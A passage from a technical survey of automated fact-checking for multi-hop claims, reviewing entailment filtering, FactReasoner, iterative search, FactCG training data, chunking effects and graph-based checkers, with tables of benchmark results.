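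The last check is the most informative because it directly tests the proposed explanation. If single passages fail because each contains only half of the evidence, the two needed passages should succeed together. On 200 HotpotQA questions, with the correct answer filled in, the AUC rose from 0.664 for single passages to 0.881 for pairs.

| Pair | Average length | Average entailment probability |
|---|---|---|
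| Two needed passages | 148 words | 0.540 |
| One needed, one unneeded | 172 words | 0.127 |
| Two unneeded passages | 198 words | 0.025 |

Half of the evidence receives much less than half of the score. But ranking pairs well on average is easier than choosing the right one. When the answer was left vague, ranking the pairs by score gave an AUC of 0.811, yet the top-scoring pair was correct only 44 per cent of the time.

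Filtering passages one at a time lowered the share of correct answers on HotpotQA from 47.0 to 33.6 per cent. Choosing the best pair of passages avoided most of that loss but did no better than giving the answering model all five retrieved passages.

FActScore's checker avoids this mistake because it reads its five passages together. The system for multi-hop questions described earlier makes the mistake because it scores each statement by its single best document. Any checker that searches with the wording of the claim may miss the second passage for the same reason that Kumar's filter discarded it.

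### Asking about one hop at a time

Each question in MuSiQue comes with a human-made split into sub-questions. Split this way, the *Kiss and Tell* question would become "Who played Corliss Archer?" followed by "What government position did Shirley Temple hold?" Kumar tested whether the entailment model could find the passage for a later hop when the statement came from that hop's sub-question.

| Source of the statement | AUC |
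|---|---|
| Original question | 0.546 |
| Automatic split, from the question alone | 0.533 |
| Automatic split, from the question and the top retrieved passage | 0.637 |
| Human-made split | 0.840 |
| Human-made split, with the sub-question's answer filled in | 0.936 |

The score of 0.840 is an upper bound, because Kumar filled in the answers to the earlier sub-questions. The later sub-question therefore contains the bridge entity's name, which a real system would have to find.

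When a language model with 7 billion parameters split the questions automatically, the results depended on that discovery. The AUC was 0.661 when the top retrieved passage was one of the needed ones, and 0.546 when it wasn't, the same as for the original question. Only two-hop questions improved, with an AUC of 0.710, compared with about 0.56 at three and four hops. Kumar's prompt asked for only one follow-up question, and splitting step by step might work better on longer chains.

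This is one researcher's study with small models. The main entailment model had 184 million parameters, and the models that wrote the answers had at most 3 billion. Larger models would probably split questions better. They might also classify the Temple passage as useful because their training data included who starred in the film, though that would not help with an obscure company.

Discarding evidence may do more harm when the answering model is stronger. On HotpotQA, the one-at-a-time filter trailed the best practical alternative by 4.6 points with the smallest answering model and by 19.4 points with the largest. A stronger model loses more because it could have used the missing passage.

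### Matching evidence to sub-claims

A fact-checker can split a claim into sub-claims, much as a program can use sub-questions to help it recognise evidence. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, found that splitting claims helps only under strict conditions.

They took 399 complex claims from Twitter posts about five breaking news events and split them into 1,169 sub-claims with FActScore's method. Annotators labelled each sub-claim true, false or unverified, and highlighted the sentences in news articles that justified the label. A language model, Qwen3-14B, then judged whether each whole claim was true.

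The researchers varied the evidence and the sub-claim labels that the model received. The model saw either all of the claim's evidence, repeated after every sub-claim, or only the highlighted sentences that matched each sub-claim. The labels were correct, predicted by another program, or left out. The table shows F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. Judging the claim without splitting it gave an F1 of 0.564.

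| Sub-claim labels | All evidence repeated | Matched evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.587 | 0.627 |
| None | 0.581 | 0.549 |
| Predicted by Qwen3-14B | 0.434 | 0.596 |
| Predicted by a graph neural network | 0.442 | 0.584 |

With correct labels, splitting a claim clearly helped when each sub-claim had its own evidence. The gain was smaller and not statistically significant when the same evidence was repeated for every sub-claim. Without labels, splitting scored below leaving the claim whole, even when each sub-claim had its own evidence.

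Wrong labels lowered the score most when the evidence was repeated, to about 0.44. With matched evidence, the scores stayed slightly above the unsplit claim's score, keeping between a third and a half of the gain from correct labels. The scores with predicted labels varied a lot between runs, so even this small gain is uncertain.

The kind of error also seems to matter. The graph network was much worse than Qwen at labelling sub-claims (46 against 57 out of 100), yet its labels led to nearly the same scores for whole claims. It marked 35 per cent of sub-claims as unverified, compared with 16 per cent for Qwen. Akhter and colleagues conclude that marking a sub-claim "unverified" does less harm than confidently mislabelling it.

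They also tried two existing collections that have no matched evidence or sub-claim labels. Splitting lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688 on MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects, and made no significant difference on COVID-Fact.

One of their examples shows that correct labels for the sub-claims do not determine the label for the whole post. A post about the 2015 Germanwings crash said that a jet carrying 148 people had crashed in southern France on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. News reports gave 144 passengers and six crew, so the annotators marked the number false. They marked the other three sub-claims true, which makes factual precision 3/4. The dataset still labels the post true, because in the first hours the crash itself mattered more than the exact number.

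Like many claims in breaking news, this post lists several details of one event and has no bridge entity. The study is therefore good evidence that mismatched evidence can cancel the benefit of splitting, but weaker evidence about chains. In the ownership example, a checker could match each of the four shareholdings to the right register entry and still have to add 30 and 25 to learn that P controls T.

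### FactReasoner and pairwise relations

*FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) uses probability theory to combine evidence. It splits a text into claims and searches for passages in the usual way, then treats every claim and passage as a statement that may be true or false. Each claim starts with a 0.5 probability of being true and each passage with 0.99, on the assumption that sources are reliable.

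A language model compares statements in pairs. It labels each pair by whether one statement entails the other, contradicts it or has no bearing on it, and gives a probability for that relation. The program combines these relations into a final probability for each claim.

In the paper's example, one passage entails a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. Each passage contributes one weight to the possibility that the claim is true and another to the possibility that it is false:

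| Passage | Weight if the claim is true | Weight if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Entails the claim (0.8) | 0.8 | 0.206 |
| Contradicts the claim (0.9) | 0.108 | 0.9 |

The weights 0.206 and 0.108 are slightly above 0.2 and 0.1 because each passage has a 1 per cent chance of being false. The claim's probability is then

$$P(\text{true})=\frac{0.8\times 0.108}{0.8\times 0.108+0.206\times 0.9}\approx 0.32$$

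so the claim is probably false. Now the system finds a third passage, which contradicts the second and has no bearing on the claim. The second passage becomes less credible, and the claim's probability rises to 0.59. FActScore assumes that its sources don't conflict, whereas this method can weigh them against each other.

The program cannot combine passages that prove a claim only jointly, because every relation connects exactly two statements. Suppose one passage names the designer of the barrier in the Korvan claim and another names the town it protects. Neither passage entails or contradicts the claim, and neither entails or contradicts the other. The program therefore has no relation to use, and the claim's probability stays at 0.5 however many such passages are found. Marinescu and colleagues call such claims "undecided". A claim counts as supported only if its probability is above 0.5,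 so the text loses a point even though the passages together prove the claim.

Their definition of support has the same limit, because it requires at least one passage that supports the claim by itself. A claim can also be undecided because the search found nothing relevant, and a probability of 0.5 does not distinguish the two cases.

The experiments show what the method does gain. On 157 ChatGPT biographies with human labels, using Llama-3.1-70B, the researchers compared three versions of FactReasoner with FActScore:

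| Method | F1 | Undecided claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 0.73 | Not a category |
| Each claim compared with its own passages | 0.71 | 16 |
| Each claim compared with all passages | 0.83 | 9 |
| The same, plus relations between passages | 0.83 | 9 |

Pooling produced the improvement because a passage retrieved for one claim often supports another. Relations between passages added nothing here, mostly because the passages agreed. Pooling would also help with the Korvan claim, because searches for the two separate links would probably retrieve both passages. The program would then have all the evidence it needs, but it would have no way to combine it.

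The mathematics allows a relation among three or more statements, but the number of comparisons grows quickly. With 30 claims and 60 passages, comparing each claim with each passage takes 1,800 model calls, and comparing each claim with every pair of passages takes 53,100.

Li and colleagues reduce that number by starting with single passages and building up to larger groups. Their program first classifies each passage as supporting the claim fully, partly or not at all. It then combines only the partly supporting passages, first in pairs, then in threes, and stops when a group fully supports the claim. On the Wikipedia claims, the group it chose exactly matched an annotator's group 64 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for a method that judged passages singly and then joined all the partial ones. On SciFact, a set of biomedical claims, the results were 59 and 48 per cent.

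Li and colleagues acknowledge that the worst cases still take too long for everyday use. The first step can also discard evidence needed for a derived conclusion. The program would keep both Korvan passages because each supports part of the claim. But "A owns 30 per cent of T" supports no part of "P controls T" as worded, so a strict model would discard that passage before the program could combine it with the others.

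### Checkers that search repeatedly

One could object that none of this machinery is necessary, because a capable language model could search, read the results, identify what is missing, search again, and then judge the claim using all the evidence. SAFE already makes several searches per claim. *MERMAID* (2026) describes a checker that alternates between reasoning and searching, stores evidence for later claims, and bases its verdict on everything it has gathered. Such a checker could discover the Maren Barrier in one search and look it up in the next.

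Results from question answering support this reply for short chains. In *HyperProve* (2026), follow-up queries added an average of 41 percentage points to the share of needed passages found after the first hop. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested search agents from six AI companies and defined a question's hops as the number of linked look-ups the test's design assigned to it. All six agents answered every two-hop question correctly in the easier version of the test, and 92 to 100 per cent of them in the harder version, where the evidence was buried. Accuracy was generally lowest at four or five hops. One agent, Fable, scored 68 and 71 per cent on those questions in the harder version.

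Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, studied why longer chains fail. Their system, built on the older GPT-4.1-mini, writes a sub-question, searches, and repeats. They counted each of MuSiQue's sub-questions as one hop and checked whether the passages retrieved so far contained the fact it needed. They did for 68.5 per cent of first hops but only 18.5 per cent of fourth hops. Later searches depend on names found in earlier ones, so one miss can make the rest fail.

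Searching again when the needed passage was missing raised accuracy by 9 or 25 points, depending on the method. Another search made no real difference when the system had already found the expected passage but that passage did not state the fact. Such gaps affected 27 per cent of hops, or about 9 per cent by a stricter count. Mo and colleagues found that, for nearly all of them, no other passage in the collection stated the fact either.

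Results for fact-checking are weaker. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested a checker that could ask for a second search if it was unsure. The table shows its accuracy on two small sets of claims.

| Evidence | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Second search if needed | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| Correct evidence supplied | 87.3% | 70.9% |

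The second search increased the number of claims judged correctly by six on one set and reduced it by two on the other. Supplying the correct evidence helped far more, so most of the errors on AVeriTeC came from the search.

The most detailed test is by Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* They checked 293 claims with a model of 9 billion parameters and followed the evidence from the search to the verdict. They illustrate the problem with the claim "The founder of Acme was born in France", which needs three passages:

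- Mira founded Acme.
- Mira was born in Alder.
- Alder is a city in France.

The last passage shares only the country's name with the claim. One of the methods they tested suits such chains, because it must find the name "Mira" before it searches for Mira's birthplace. It did 14 to 23 points worse than a single search, largely because it often broke the required output format, which counted as an error. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether planning a chain of searches can work.

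Their other methods for repeated searching mostly worked as intended but showed no consistent benefit. When the checker had to search all of Wikipedia, a single search missed some of the needed evidence for 19 of 128 claims, and the two methods that asked follow-up questions recovered very little of it. The researchers then tested an agent that chose its own searches, using 714 new claims. These came from FEVER, a collection of short claims based on Wikipedia, and FEVER 2.0, which adds claims written to trip up checkers. The agent used almost nine times as many model calls as a single search and scored 1.5 points lower, a difference within the margin of error. A single search found all the evidence for 63 per cent of the claims that had evidence to find, so most of those claims probably did not need a chain of searches.

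Pavlíček and colleagues also examined what happened after the evidence was found. In a version of the test with small, hand-picked collections of evidence, the checker answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that were in fact true or false, although it had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model itself did not reach a verdict in 15 of those 33 cases, and a fixed rule overturned its verdict in the other 18.

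One of those rules accepts a verdict of "supported" only if the model has marked at least one passage as supporting the claim. In two cases, the model correctly concluded that two passages together supported a claim, and it marked each as partial support. The rule then discarded the correct verdict because neither passage was sufficient alone. Two cases are too few to show how common this is, but they show that a checker can reason correctly over joint evidence and still return the wrong verdict.

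The argument that repeated search can solve this problem is therefore partly right. A model that checks claims separately can still verify a derived conclusion if that conclusion is on the list of claims and the model can follow the chain of evidence. The failures come from narrower design choices, such as searching only with the claim's own words, scoring passages one at a time, or requiring a single passage that proves the claim. Better models make the search more likely to succeed, but that doesn't help if a rule discards their verdicts.

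*Demystifying deep search* (2025) describes a verifier without that restriction. A system that proposes an answer must list the claims behind it and link each one to a source. The verifier checks that each source entails its claim, and then that the claims together lead to the answer. Claim-by-claim checking lacks this second check. It is easier here than in fact-checking because the system has to write out its chain of claims, whereas a finished report may give only the conclusion.

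Checking "P controls T" would take at least three searches, one for T's shareholders and one each for the owners of A and B. OpenAI's checker for GPT-5 allowed three searches per claim, so it could not verify this one if any search failed.

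## Training a checker on multi-hop claims: FactCG

Once a search has found the evidence, a model still has to judge whether it supports the claim. Large language models do this well, but the cost adds up. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) calculated that checking one FActScore biography takes between 130 and 205 separate judgements. They trained a small model specifically for this task. On about 13,000 test claims, its accuracy was within a percentage point of GPT-4's, and running it cost 24 cents, compared with $107 for GPT-4.

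A small checker learns from examples, each with a document, a claim and a label of "supported" or "unsupported". If the examples contain few multi-hop claims, the checker gets little practice at connecting facts. Lei, Li and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) thought MiniCheck had this problem. In *FactCG*, they measured how often language models write multi-hop claims, then generated training examples to match.

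### How common multi-hop claims are

The team used RAGTruth, a collection in which six language models answered questions, summarised news and turned structured data into prose, working from documents they were given. For each task, the researchers sampled 500 documents and kept the models' sentences whole. They then counted hops as follows:

1. GPT-4o lists the relations in the document as triples.
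2. GPT-4o picks out the triples that the claim uses.
3. The number of these triples that connect through shared entities is the claim's hop count. If the triples form separate groups, only the largest group counts.

The last column applies the same count to training claims from MiniCheck.

| Hops | Data to text | News summaries | Question answering | MiniCheck training claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
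| 1 | 42.6% | 42.7% | 51.1% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 32.1% | 36.6% | 32.9% | 22.6% |
| 3 | 17.3% | 15.2% | 10.9% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 6.5% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| 5 or more | 1.4% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| **2 or more** | **57%** | **57%** | **49%** | **29%** |

These figures probably overstate how often a checker must reason along a chain, because they count connected triples, not steps of inference. "Ilse Korvan is a Dutch engineer who studied in Delft" gives three triples that share Korvan, so it counts as three hops, but a checker can verify each fact separately.

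The method can also miss real multi-hop claims. GPT-4o is asked for triples that "exist in the provided sentence", but "P controls T" contains none of the four shareholdings behind it. GPT-4o may sometimes look beyond the wording, since its instructions include an example that matches "the same nationality" to two triples about two film-makers. Lei and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty with the example of a claim that a shop opens two days a week, which doesn't exactly match one triple for opening on Monday and another for opening on Tuesday.

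The count covers only supported claims, because the document may contain no chain for an unsupported claim. It therefore can't show whether models make more mistakes on longer chains.

Another weakness of the comparison with MiniCheck is that the table covers only one of the two kinds of training data Tang and colleagues generated, the kind that starts from real documents. Claims in that data average 12 words, partly because the method breaks sentences into facts and recombines them, so some of the gap probably reflects shorter claims. For the other kind, GPT-4 wrote documents in which every fact in a claim needs two sentences to support it. Including those examples might have narrowed the gap.

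### Generating examples from a graph

Lei and colleagues' main idea is to choose the chain first and then write the claim. Suppose a document contains these three sentences: "Ilse Korvan designed the Maren Barrier. The barrier protects Veldhaven. Veldhaven is the home port of the ferry *Sterna*."

1. **Draw the graph.** GPT-4o extracts the document's triples.
2. **Choose a chain.** A program selects three or four links in a row, here Korvan–Maren Barrier–Veldhaven–*Sterna*.
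3. **Write the claim.** GPT-4o writes a sentence that includes every entity in the chain.
4. **Delete one relation.** The program picks a link at random, and GPT-4o rewrites the document without it, changing as little as possible.

If the program picks the link between the barrier and the town, the result is a pair of examples with the same claim, "Korvan designed the Maren Barrier, which protects Veldhaven, the home port of the *Sterna*":

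| Document | Label |
|---|---|
| Korvan designed the Maren Barrier. The barrier protects Veldhaven. Veldhaven is the home port of the *Sterna*. | Supported |
| Korvan designed the Maren Barrier. Veldhaven is the home port of the *Sterna*. | Unsupported |

Every name in the claim still appears in the second document, so a model that only matches names will get the label wrong. To label the claim correctly, a model has to detect that nothing in the document connects the barrier to the town.

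The program builds each pair so that the second document lacks a relation the claim uses, so the labels need no model judgement. MiniCheck's method, by contrast, removes sentences one at a time and asks a language model whether the rest still supports each fact, so a wrong answer becomes a wrong label. It also needs many model calls for a long document.

FactCG's labels can still be wrong if GPT-4o makes a mistake while writing. For example, if the document mentions twice that the barrier protects Veldhaven and the rewrite removes only one mention, the claim is still supported but is labeled "unsupported", and no later step would catch the error.

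These claims also name every entity in the chain, so a checker can look for the links one by one. To make harder claims, which can leave out the bridge entity's name, the team used the multi-hop questions in HotpotQA and MuSiQue. GPT-4o turned each question and its answer into a statement. A question like the one about *Kiss and Tell* becomes a claim about "the woman who played Corliss Archer" that doesn't name Shirley Temple. The team made the unsupported examples by deleting a relation, as before, or by using MuSiQue questions that cannot be answered from the supplied text.

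The team added 14,646 examples made from questions and 2,068 made from document chains to MiniCheck's training data. None of the document chains could resemble the ownership of T, because the program discards graphs with loops. P, A, T and B form a loop because the graphs ignore the direction of a relation.

### Results on LLM-AggreFact

The main test was LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that Tang and colleagues assembled from existing collections of human-labelled claims. It now has 11 datasets and 29,320 test claims. The overall score is the average of the balanced accuracy on each dataset.

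A trained checker gives each claim a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns that score into a verdict. For their main results, Lei and colleagues used separate validation claims to choose the best threshold for each dataset. They also reported results with a fixed threshold of 0.5. The table compares MiniCheck and FactCG built on the same three base models, which have 0.4 to 0.8 billion parameters.

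| Base model | MiniCheck, tuned | FactCG, tuned | MiniCheck, fixed | FactCG, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 74.4 | 75.4 | 73.5 | 73.4 |
| DeBERTa | 74.1 | 77.2 | 73.1 | 75.6 |
| Flan-T5 | 75.5 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 75.0 |

GPT-4o scored 75.9 regardless of the threshold. The best FactCG model beat it by 1.3 points with tuned thresholds and trailed it by 0.3 with a fixed one. With a fixed threshold, the new training data helped only the DeBERTa version. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* ranks systems without tuning for each dataset, which better reflects how a checker would perform on unfamiliar material. Someone with labelled examples of their own documents could tune the threshold and might get the larger gain.

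To find out which training data mattered, the team retrained the models without some of it. The table shows how the average score changed, with tuned thresholds.

| Data removed | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document chains | −0.73 | −0.54 | −1.07 |
| Question-based examples | −0.70 | −0.09 | −0.90 |
| Both | −1.85 | −3.08 | −1.26 |

For DeBERTa, the 2,068 examples from document chains were enough to keep nearly all of the gain. Almost a third of its 3.08-point loss came from one dataset of news summaries, AggreFact-CNN, where the score fell by 10 points. That dataset has only 57 unsupported test claims, so changing the verdict on one such claim moves the score by almost a point. The team also ran each experiment only once.

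No version replaced the multi-hop examples with the same number of single-hop ones, so some of the improvement may come from having more data. Results on LLM-AggreFact can't rule this out, because its claims rarely depend on widely separated evidence, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge.

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence by testing harder claims separately. To build a multi-hop claim, they had a language model take a fact from one Wikipedia page, write a question about it and answer the question from another page, then repeat the process. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on standard entailment data, with and without 25,200 of these examples. The scores are F1, averaged over the two labels.

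| Test claims | Without multi-hop data | With multi-hop data | o1 with sample answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact sample | 80.8 | 81.1 | 85.4 |
| HoVer (multi-hop) | 75.6 | 81.0 | 85.3 |
| CoverBench (complex claims) | 58.5 | 66.0 | 75.1 |

The extra data hardly changed the score on ordinary claims but raised it by 5 to 8 points on harder ones, which suggests that the model learned something specific to complex claims. The model still scored well below o1, a much larger general model from OpenAI.

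Seo and colleagues also found that 7 per cent of the 1,749 claims they collected were mislabelled and another 9 per cent were ambiguous. After they corrected or removed these claims, a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model fell from second place to fifth among nine checkers. Differences of a point or two between checkers may therefore reflect errors in the labels.

### Testing whether the model connects facts

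A model can answer a multi-hop question correctly without connecting the facts it depends on. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, call this disconnected reasoning. In their example, the question is which country became independent in the year the Cold War began. A model should find that the Cold War began in 1947 and look for a country that became independent that year. But if only one passage gives a date of independence, the model can pick the country in that passage without knowing when the Cold War began.

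Their test splits the needed facts into two groups and withholds each group in turn. If simply combining the model's two outputs gives the right answer, the model could have reached it without connecting the facts. On HotpotQA, XLNet, a language model of the time, had an F1 score of 72, but only about 18 of those points required connecting facts.

Lei and colleagues adapted the idea to checking. They used WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia claims in which annotators had marked the sentences needed to support each claim. They chose supported claims that needed at least two sentences, then deleted enough evidence to leave every marked set incomplete. A checker passes only if it accepts the claim given the full document and rejects it after the deletion. The first column below is calculated from the other two, which the team reported.

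| Checker | Accepts with full document | Share of those then rejected | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, RoBERTa | 71% | 34% | 24% |
| FactCG, RoBERTa | 45% | 54% | 24% |
| MiniCheck, DeBERTa | 70% | 38% | 27% |
| FactCG, DeBERTa | 76% | 45% | 34% |
| MiniCheck, Flan-T5 | 78% | 37% | 29% |
| FactCG, Flan-T5 | 71% | 46% | 32% |

The RoBERTa version of FactCG has the highest share in the middle column, but only because it accepts far fewer true claims in the first place. It passes no more often than MiniCheck. The DeBERTa version is a real improvement because it accepts more true claims and also rejects claims more often when evidence is missing. Of the claims it had approved, however, it still accepts 55 per cent after evidence they need is removed.

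The test measures whether a checker detects missing evidence, which is necessary for multi-hop checking but not sufficient. If a claim only lists two facts, a checker can detect that one is missing from the evidence by looking for each separately, without following a chain between them.

### Trained checkers in 2026

Larger models have overtaken FactCG. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the five best systems on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard on 15 November 2026 were "decision models", which answer closed questions with a probability instead of writing text. The leader, nimble-v4-max, scored 79.5, while the DeBERTa version of FactCG scored 75.6 with a fixed threshold. With 27 billion parameters, nimble-v4-max is more than 60 times as large. Progress between the two was gradual, and *HalluGuard* (2025) gives intermediate scores of 77.4 for the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck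 and 77.2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore, which combines two decision models with a general language model. It scored 79.51, with a margin of error of about one point, so it is level with nimble-v4-max. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the general model alone scored 79.6 and the full system 80.0, a difference too small to be meaningful. Specialised checkers are now little more accurate than a strong general model, though they can be much cheaper.

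FactCG had the best published score on AggreFact-CNN, 70.1, until GauntletScore reached 76.5. Each claim in that dataset is a whole news summary, and those with errors usually have just one wrong detail. GauntletScore corrected 15 wrong verdicts from one of its decision models, eight of them by checking the summary one sentence at a time. Splitting is useful for this kind of error but less useful for claims that are already single sentences. When Tang and colleagues split such claims into facts, GPT-4's average score rose by 0.3 points and their best model's fell by 1.4.

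The leaderboard has no separate score for multi-hop claims, so it doesn't show whether the newer checkers are any better at following chains.

### Chains split between chunks

FactCG's models can read only a limited amount of text at once. At run time, the program cuts a document into chunks of 400 or 550 tokens, or roughly 300 to 400 words, and scores the claim against each chunk. The highest score decides:

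$$M(D,c)=\max_k M(d_k,c)$$

Here *D* is the document, *c* is the claim and *d<sub>k</sub>* is chunk *k*. If the links of a chain fall in different chunks, no chunk supports the whole claim, so the checker will probably reject it, however well it connects facts within a chunk. The training doesn't prepare the checker for chains that span chunks, because the documents in the chain examples average only about 164 words.

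Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, measured the effect by running one checker twice, on whole documents and on chunks of 500 tokens. The checker was the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, which can read long documents. To find claims that draw on distant passages, they calculated

$$\text{R2-diff}=R(D,c)-\max_k R(d_k,c)$$

where *R* is the share of the claim's pairs of neighbouring words that also occur in the text. A value above zero means that no single chunk contains all the matching pairs. For these claims, chunking changed the verdict from "supported" to "unsupported" more than 10 per cent of the time on 8 of 11 datasets. The opposite change always stayed below 5 per cent. Some of these claims may simply list facts from different passages, but a claim that depends on a chain has the same problem.

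Lei and colleagues suggest dividing documents by topic. This would keep related sentences together, but a chain often runs from one topic to another. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a checker that uses overlapping chunks of five sizes, from a sixteenth of the document to the whole of it. The result still depends on the best chunk alone, but the largest chunk contains every link in the chain. To use that chunk, the model has to find the links among everything else in the document.

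Reading the whole document doesn't help if the links are in different documents. MiniCheck accepts a claim only if at least one document supports it on its own. Tang and colleagues note that a checker could join several documents before judging, but they did not find this necessary for any of their datasets.

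## Checking a claim as a graph of entities

Checkers such as MiniCheck can read documents one at a time because few test claims need more than one. More than 87 per cent of the claims in FEVER need only a single Wikipedia article. *HOVER* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) made multi-hop checking a separate task, with 26,000 claims that each need two, three or four articles. Several systems now check such claims by representing them as graphs of entities and relations.

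### How HoVer adds hops

Jiang and colleagues began with questions from HotpotQA, each of which draws on two articles. Writers turned a question and its answer into a claim, then replaced a name in the claim with a description from another article. The table shows how one claim grows this way, in shortened form.

| Hops | Claim | Name replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Patrick Carpentier races a Ford Fusion, a 2006 model, in NASCAR's Sprint Cup. | None |
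| 3 | The 1997 CART season's Rookie of the Year races a Ford Fusion, a 2006 model, in NASCAR's Sprint Cup. | Patrick Carpentier |
| 4 | The 1997 CART season's Rookie of the Year races the car that Trevor Bayne drives, a 2006 model, in NASCAR's Sprint Cup. | Ford Fusion |

To check the last version, a reader has to learn from the article on the 1997 season that the rookie was Carpentier, and from Bayne's article that the car is a Ford Fusion. Carpentier's article then confirms the car and the series, and the Fusion's article gives the year. Carpentier and the Fusion are bridge entities that the claim no longer names, so a search using the claim's wording can easily miss their articles.

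HoVer counts one hop for each article needed to check a claim. If every company's page lists its shareholders, "P controls T" from the ownership example is a three-hop claim, because a checker needs the pages of T, A and B.

The extra hops mainly make evidence harder to find. A keyword search that returned 100 articles included all the needed ones for 80 per cent of true claims with two hops, 39 per cent with three and 16 per cent with four. When Jiang and colleagues supplied the right evidence, the number of hops hardly mattered. BERT, a small language model, correctly judged 79.8 per cent of two-hop claims, 83.5 per cent of three-hop claims and 78.6 per cent of four-hop claims. It also got 63.7 per cent right with no evidence, so the wording of some claims reveals their labels.

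HoVer creates false claims by editing true ones, but "false" is hard to define for a multi-hop claim. Suppose the claim is that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director, and the evidence shows that he starred in one by an English director. The claim could still be true, because Bale might have made another film that year. When annotators had to separate refuted claims from unproven ones, a second annotator agreed with the label only 63 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 90 per cent when HoVer merged the two labels into "not supported". A checker can therefore get a perfect score on HoVer without distinguishing false claims from unproven ones.

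*EX-FEVER* (2023) added more than 60,000 two- and three-hop claims, each with a written explanation. Its claims also come from linked Wikipedia articles, so neither dataset shows how often people make such claims.

In *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims*, Ostrowski, Arora and colleagues (2020) studied PolitiHop, a dataset of 500 real claims that journalists at PolitiFact had checked. A single evidence sentence is enough for only 24.8 per cent of these claims, compared with 83.2 per cent in FEVER. The figure counts sentences, not relations, so some of the claims may need several separate details rather than a chain of linked facts. That might help explain why a model designed to pass information between sentences did not clearly beat BERT, which encoded each sentence separately.

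### Placeholders for unnamed entities

Two unrelated systems published in 2025 share the name GraphCheck. Jeon and Lee (2025), in *GraphCheck*, designed theirs for claims like HoVer's, which describe entities without naming them. One of their examples concerns a musician in Tall Birds who is a percussionist for a band formed in Issaquah, Washington. The system checks it as follows:

1. **Draw the graph.** GPT-4o writes the claim as triples, with a placeholder for each unnamed entity: (X, is part of, Tall Birds), (X, is a percussionist for, Y) and (Y, formed in, Issaquah).
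2. **Identify one entity.** The program searches with all the triples that contain Y. A smaller language model, FLAN-T5-XL, reads the results and fills in a name, Modest Mouse.
3. **Identify the next.** With Y known, the program searches for X and finds Davey Brozowski.
4. **Check each triple.** The program runs a new search for every completed triple, and FLAN-T5-XL decides whether the results support it.
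5. **Try other orders.** The program repeats the process with the placeholders in a different order, up to five orders in all.

The order matters because some clues are better than others. "Tall Birds" is a poor search term, since it could refer to actual birds. When the program began with X, it picked the wrong musician.

The claim passes if every triple passes in at least one order:

$$\text{supported}(c)=\max_{p}\,\min_{i}\,v(t_{p,i})$$

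Here *t<sub>p,i</sub>* is triple *i* as completed in order *p*, and *v* is 1 if the evidence supports the triple and 0 otherwise. A single unsupported triple is enough to reject an order, whereas factual precision would average the verdicts.

Placeholders also fix the careless split of "Korvan designed a barrier that protects Veldhaven". The triples (Korvan, designed, X) and (X, protects, Veldhaven) share a placeholder, so both must be true of the same barrier. Taking the maximum over more orders, though, gives a false claim more chances to pass.

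The table shows results by hop. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. "Whole claim" means that FLAN-T5-XL judged the claim in one step, without a graph.

| Evidence | Method | HoVer, 2 hops | HoVer, 3 | HoVer, 4 | EX-FEVER, 2 | EX-FEVER, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | Whole claim | 73.2 | 61.3 | 59.7 | 70.7 | 65.3 |
| Search only | Graph, one order | 73.2 | 61.0 | 52.5 | 70.0 | 56.7 |
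| Search only | Graph, up to five orders | 73.4 | 63.5 | 55.8 | 70.0 | 58.2 |
| Search only | Whole claim, then graph | 73.7 | 65.0 | 63.1 | 74.4 | 68.1 |
| Correct articles added | Whole claim | 77.6 | 66.8 | 63.2 | 89.0 | 84.8 |
| Correct articles added | Graph, up to five orders | 78.5 | 68.9 | 66.6 | 86.9 | 81.0 |
| Correct articles added | Whole claim, then graph | 75.3 | 67.2 | 64.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 |

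Trying several orders helped most on longer chains, adding 3.4 points at four hops. But with search alone, the graph method did worse than the whole-claim method on four-hop claims, because one missing article can make a triple fail, and then the whole claim fails. With the correct articles added, the graph method did better on HoVer at every hop count. It still did worse on EX-FEVER, which Jeon and Lee attribute to claims that closely copy the wording of their sources.

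The two-stage version checks the whole claim first and builds a graph only if the verdict is "not supported". It had the best scores with search alone. But of HoVer's 4,000 test claims, the first stage accepted 1,985, and about 36 per cent of those verdicts were wrong, so roughly 700 false or unproven claims passed without a graph check.

The graph's score on four-hop claims also rose from 55.8 to 59.8 when the program read up to 50 documents for claims with two or more placeholders. Jeon and Lee chose the numbers of documents that scored best, so the gain on new claims may be smaller. They report that GPT-4o often draws the graph incorrectly, for example by treating a named entity as unnamed.

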